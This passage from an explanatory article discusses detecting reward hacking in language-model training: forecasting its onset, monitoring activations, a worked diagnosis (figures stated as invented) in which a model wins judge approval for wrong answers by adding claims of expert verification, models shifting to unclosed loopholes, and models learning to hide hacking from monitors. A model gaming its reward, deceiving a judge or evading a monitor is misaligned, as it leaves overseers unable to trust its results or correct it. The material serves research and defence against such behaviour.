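| Training step only | 50% | 50% |

On the second kind of model, statistics about parameters and gradients did worse than guessing, which would score 50%. On runs where no gap appeared, the full classifier raised false alarms at about 3% of steps. When it used only the latest value of each statistic instead of its recent history, it raised them at 75% to 82% of steps.

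These results came from tiny networks and a clue that was always right. Monin also excluded runs in which the gap appeared too early to give enough warning. Every run of the second kind of model had a gap, so the false-alarm rate for that kind is unknown.

*SimHack* (2026) aims to predict hacking before the main run starts. It learns how hacking developed in a few reference runs, then simulates other training recipes so that a developer can choose one likely to delay hacking. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses involve hacking. Beigi and colleagues used a threshold of 25% in two consecutive evaluations, so the two forecasts aren't directly comparable.

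Developers can also monitor a model's activations for signs of reward hacking while it is still writing a response. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that these signs often appear in the activations before they appear in the final output. The study used only one benchmark, and the pattern differed between models, so a developer would probably need to calibrate such a monitor for each model.

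### One diagnosis from start to finish

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer science questions and rewards it when a judge model approves its answer. Approval rises from 60% to 90%, but accuracy stays at 55%. These figures are invented.

The developer starts by checking that the plateau is real. The earlier and later checkpoints answer the same 400 test questions. The later one gains 30 correct answers and loses 30, so the margin of error for the change in accuracy is 3.8 points. A frozen copy of the starting model gains only 9 and loses 8 when retested, so the model has clearly changed during training, but its accuracy has probably not improved by more than about 4 points.

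The next step is to find out which answers earned the extra approval.

| According to the answer key | Answers at each checkpoint | Approved at the start | Approved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 220 | 198 (90%) | 214 (97%) |
| Wrong | 180 | 42 (23%) | 146 (81%) |
| Total | 400 | 240 (60%) | 360 (90%) |

Of the 120 extra approvals, 104 went to answers that the key marks as wrong. The judge may have become easier to fool, but the key or the answer extractor could also be at fault, or the judge could be rewarding another real quality. The developer therefore runs five more checks.

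| Check | Result | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads 60 approved answers that the key marks as wrong | 3 are correct | 50 correct answers would point to a faulty instrument |
| A judge from another model family scores both sets of answers | Its approval rises from 58% to 61% | A rise of nearly 30 points would suggest a real improvement or a bias that both judges share |
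| The developer deletes claims such as "experts have verified this" from 100 approved wrong answers | Only 31 keep their approval | If nearly all kept it, these claims wouldn't explain the rise |
| Experts who know the correct answers compare 100 pairs of explanations without knowing which model wrote them | They prefer the trained model's explanation 49 times | 75 preferences would point to a different real quality, such as clarity |
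| A second run from the same starting model rewards correct answers | Accuracy reaches 66% | Accuracy stuck at 55% would point to a ceiling for this training recipe |

The deletion test is the best evidence of exploitation, because it changes only one feature of each answer. It needs a control, since any edit might change the judge's verdict. When the developer instead deletes a neutral sentence of similar length, 94 of the 100 answers keep their approval. The claims of expert checking therefore account for most of the difference in approval.

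The other checks narrow the possible explanations. Three mistakes in 60 would add less than 2 points to the final accuracy, so measurement error can't account for much of the gap. The second run shows that the model could have learned more. If that run had also stopped at 55%, the model would have reached a ceiling, but the judge would still have been approving many more wrong answers, so both explanations would have been true. The experts' verdict is less decisive. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model's explanations could have become slightly clearer without the comparison detecting it.

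The developer should fix the judge before training further. Restarting from the original model is probably safer than continuing from the last checkpoint, because a model can keep its ability to exploit a reward after the reward changes. The developer should repeat the checks on the new run, since the model may find a different way to exploit the judge.

### Shortcuts missing from the list

Each of these tests checks for a shortcut someone has already thought of. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of their three loopholes, the model moved to the third, which accounted for 85% to 91% of its hacks. If the developers had known about only the first two, their tests would have shown a large improvement. The US standards agency NIST points out that agents able to run code have many new opportunities to find unintended solutions, so a complete list of shortcuts is unlikely for such tasks.

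*Stable but Wrong* illustrates the same limit with a simulated search for the best experimental conditions. In 19 runs, a model wrongly ranked one region above another, and a comparison with the true values exposed the error every time. The same check flagged no errors in 19 matched cases where the model's ranking was right. But the researchers already knew which ranking to question and had the true values, and they say their method doesn't discover unknown errors.

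Passing the tests is still evidence that the model isn't relying on a shortcut. Suppose a developer thinks a run has a 30% chance of depending on a shortcut, and that the tests would catch 80% of shortcuts without raising false alarms. If the run passes, the chance of a shortcut falls to about 8%. The 80% estimate is the weak point, because nobody can measure how often the tests miss shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

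Measuring accuracy on fresh, realistic tasks is a broader check because it can reveal a problem even if the developer doesn't know the cause. It fails when the fresh tasks contain the same misleading clue as the training data, as the validation X-rays did.

A check also loses value once it influences which checkpoint the developer keeps, because it then becomes part of the proxy. Suppose that out of 100 checkpoints, 80 are sound, 10 have a shortcut that the check detects and 10 have one that it misses. Keeping only those that pass raises the share of sound checkpoints from 80% to 89%. But the 10 faulty ones left all have the shortcut that the check misses, so repeating the check provides no new information.

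Putting the check into the reward creates much stronger pressure to pass it, because every update then favours responses that do. *SimHack* warns that a model trained against a hacking monitor may learn to hide its hacking from the monitor. Developers therefore need at least one check that they don't use for training or for choosing a checkpoint, and they should replace it once they have used it for either.
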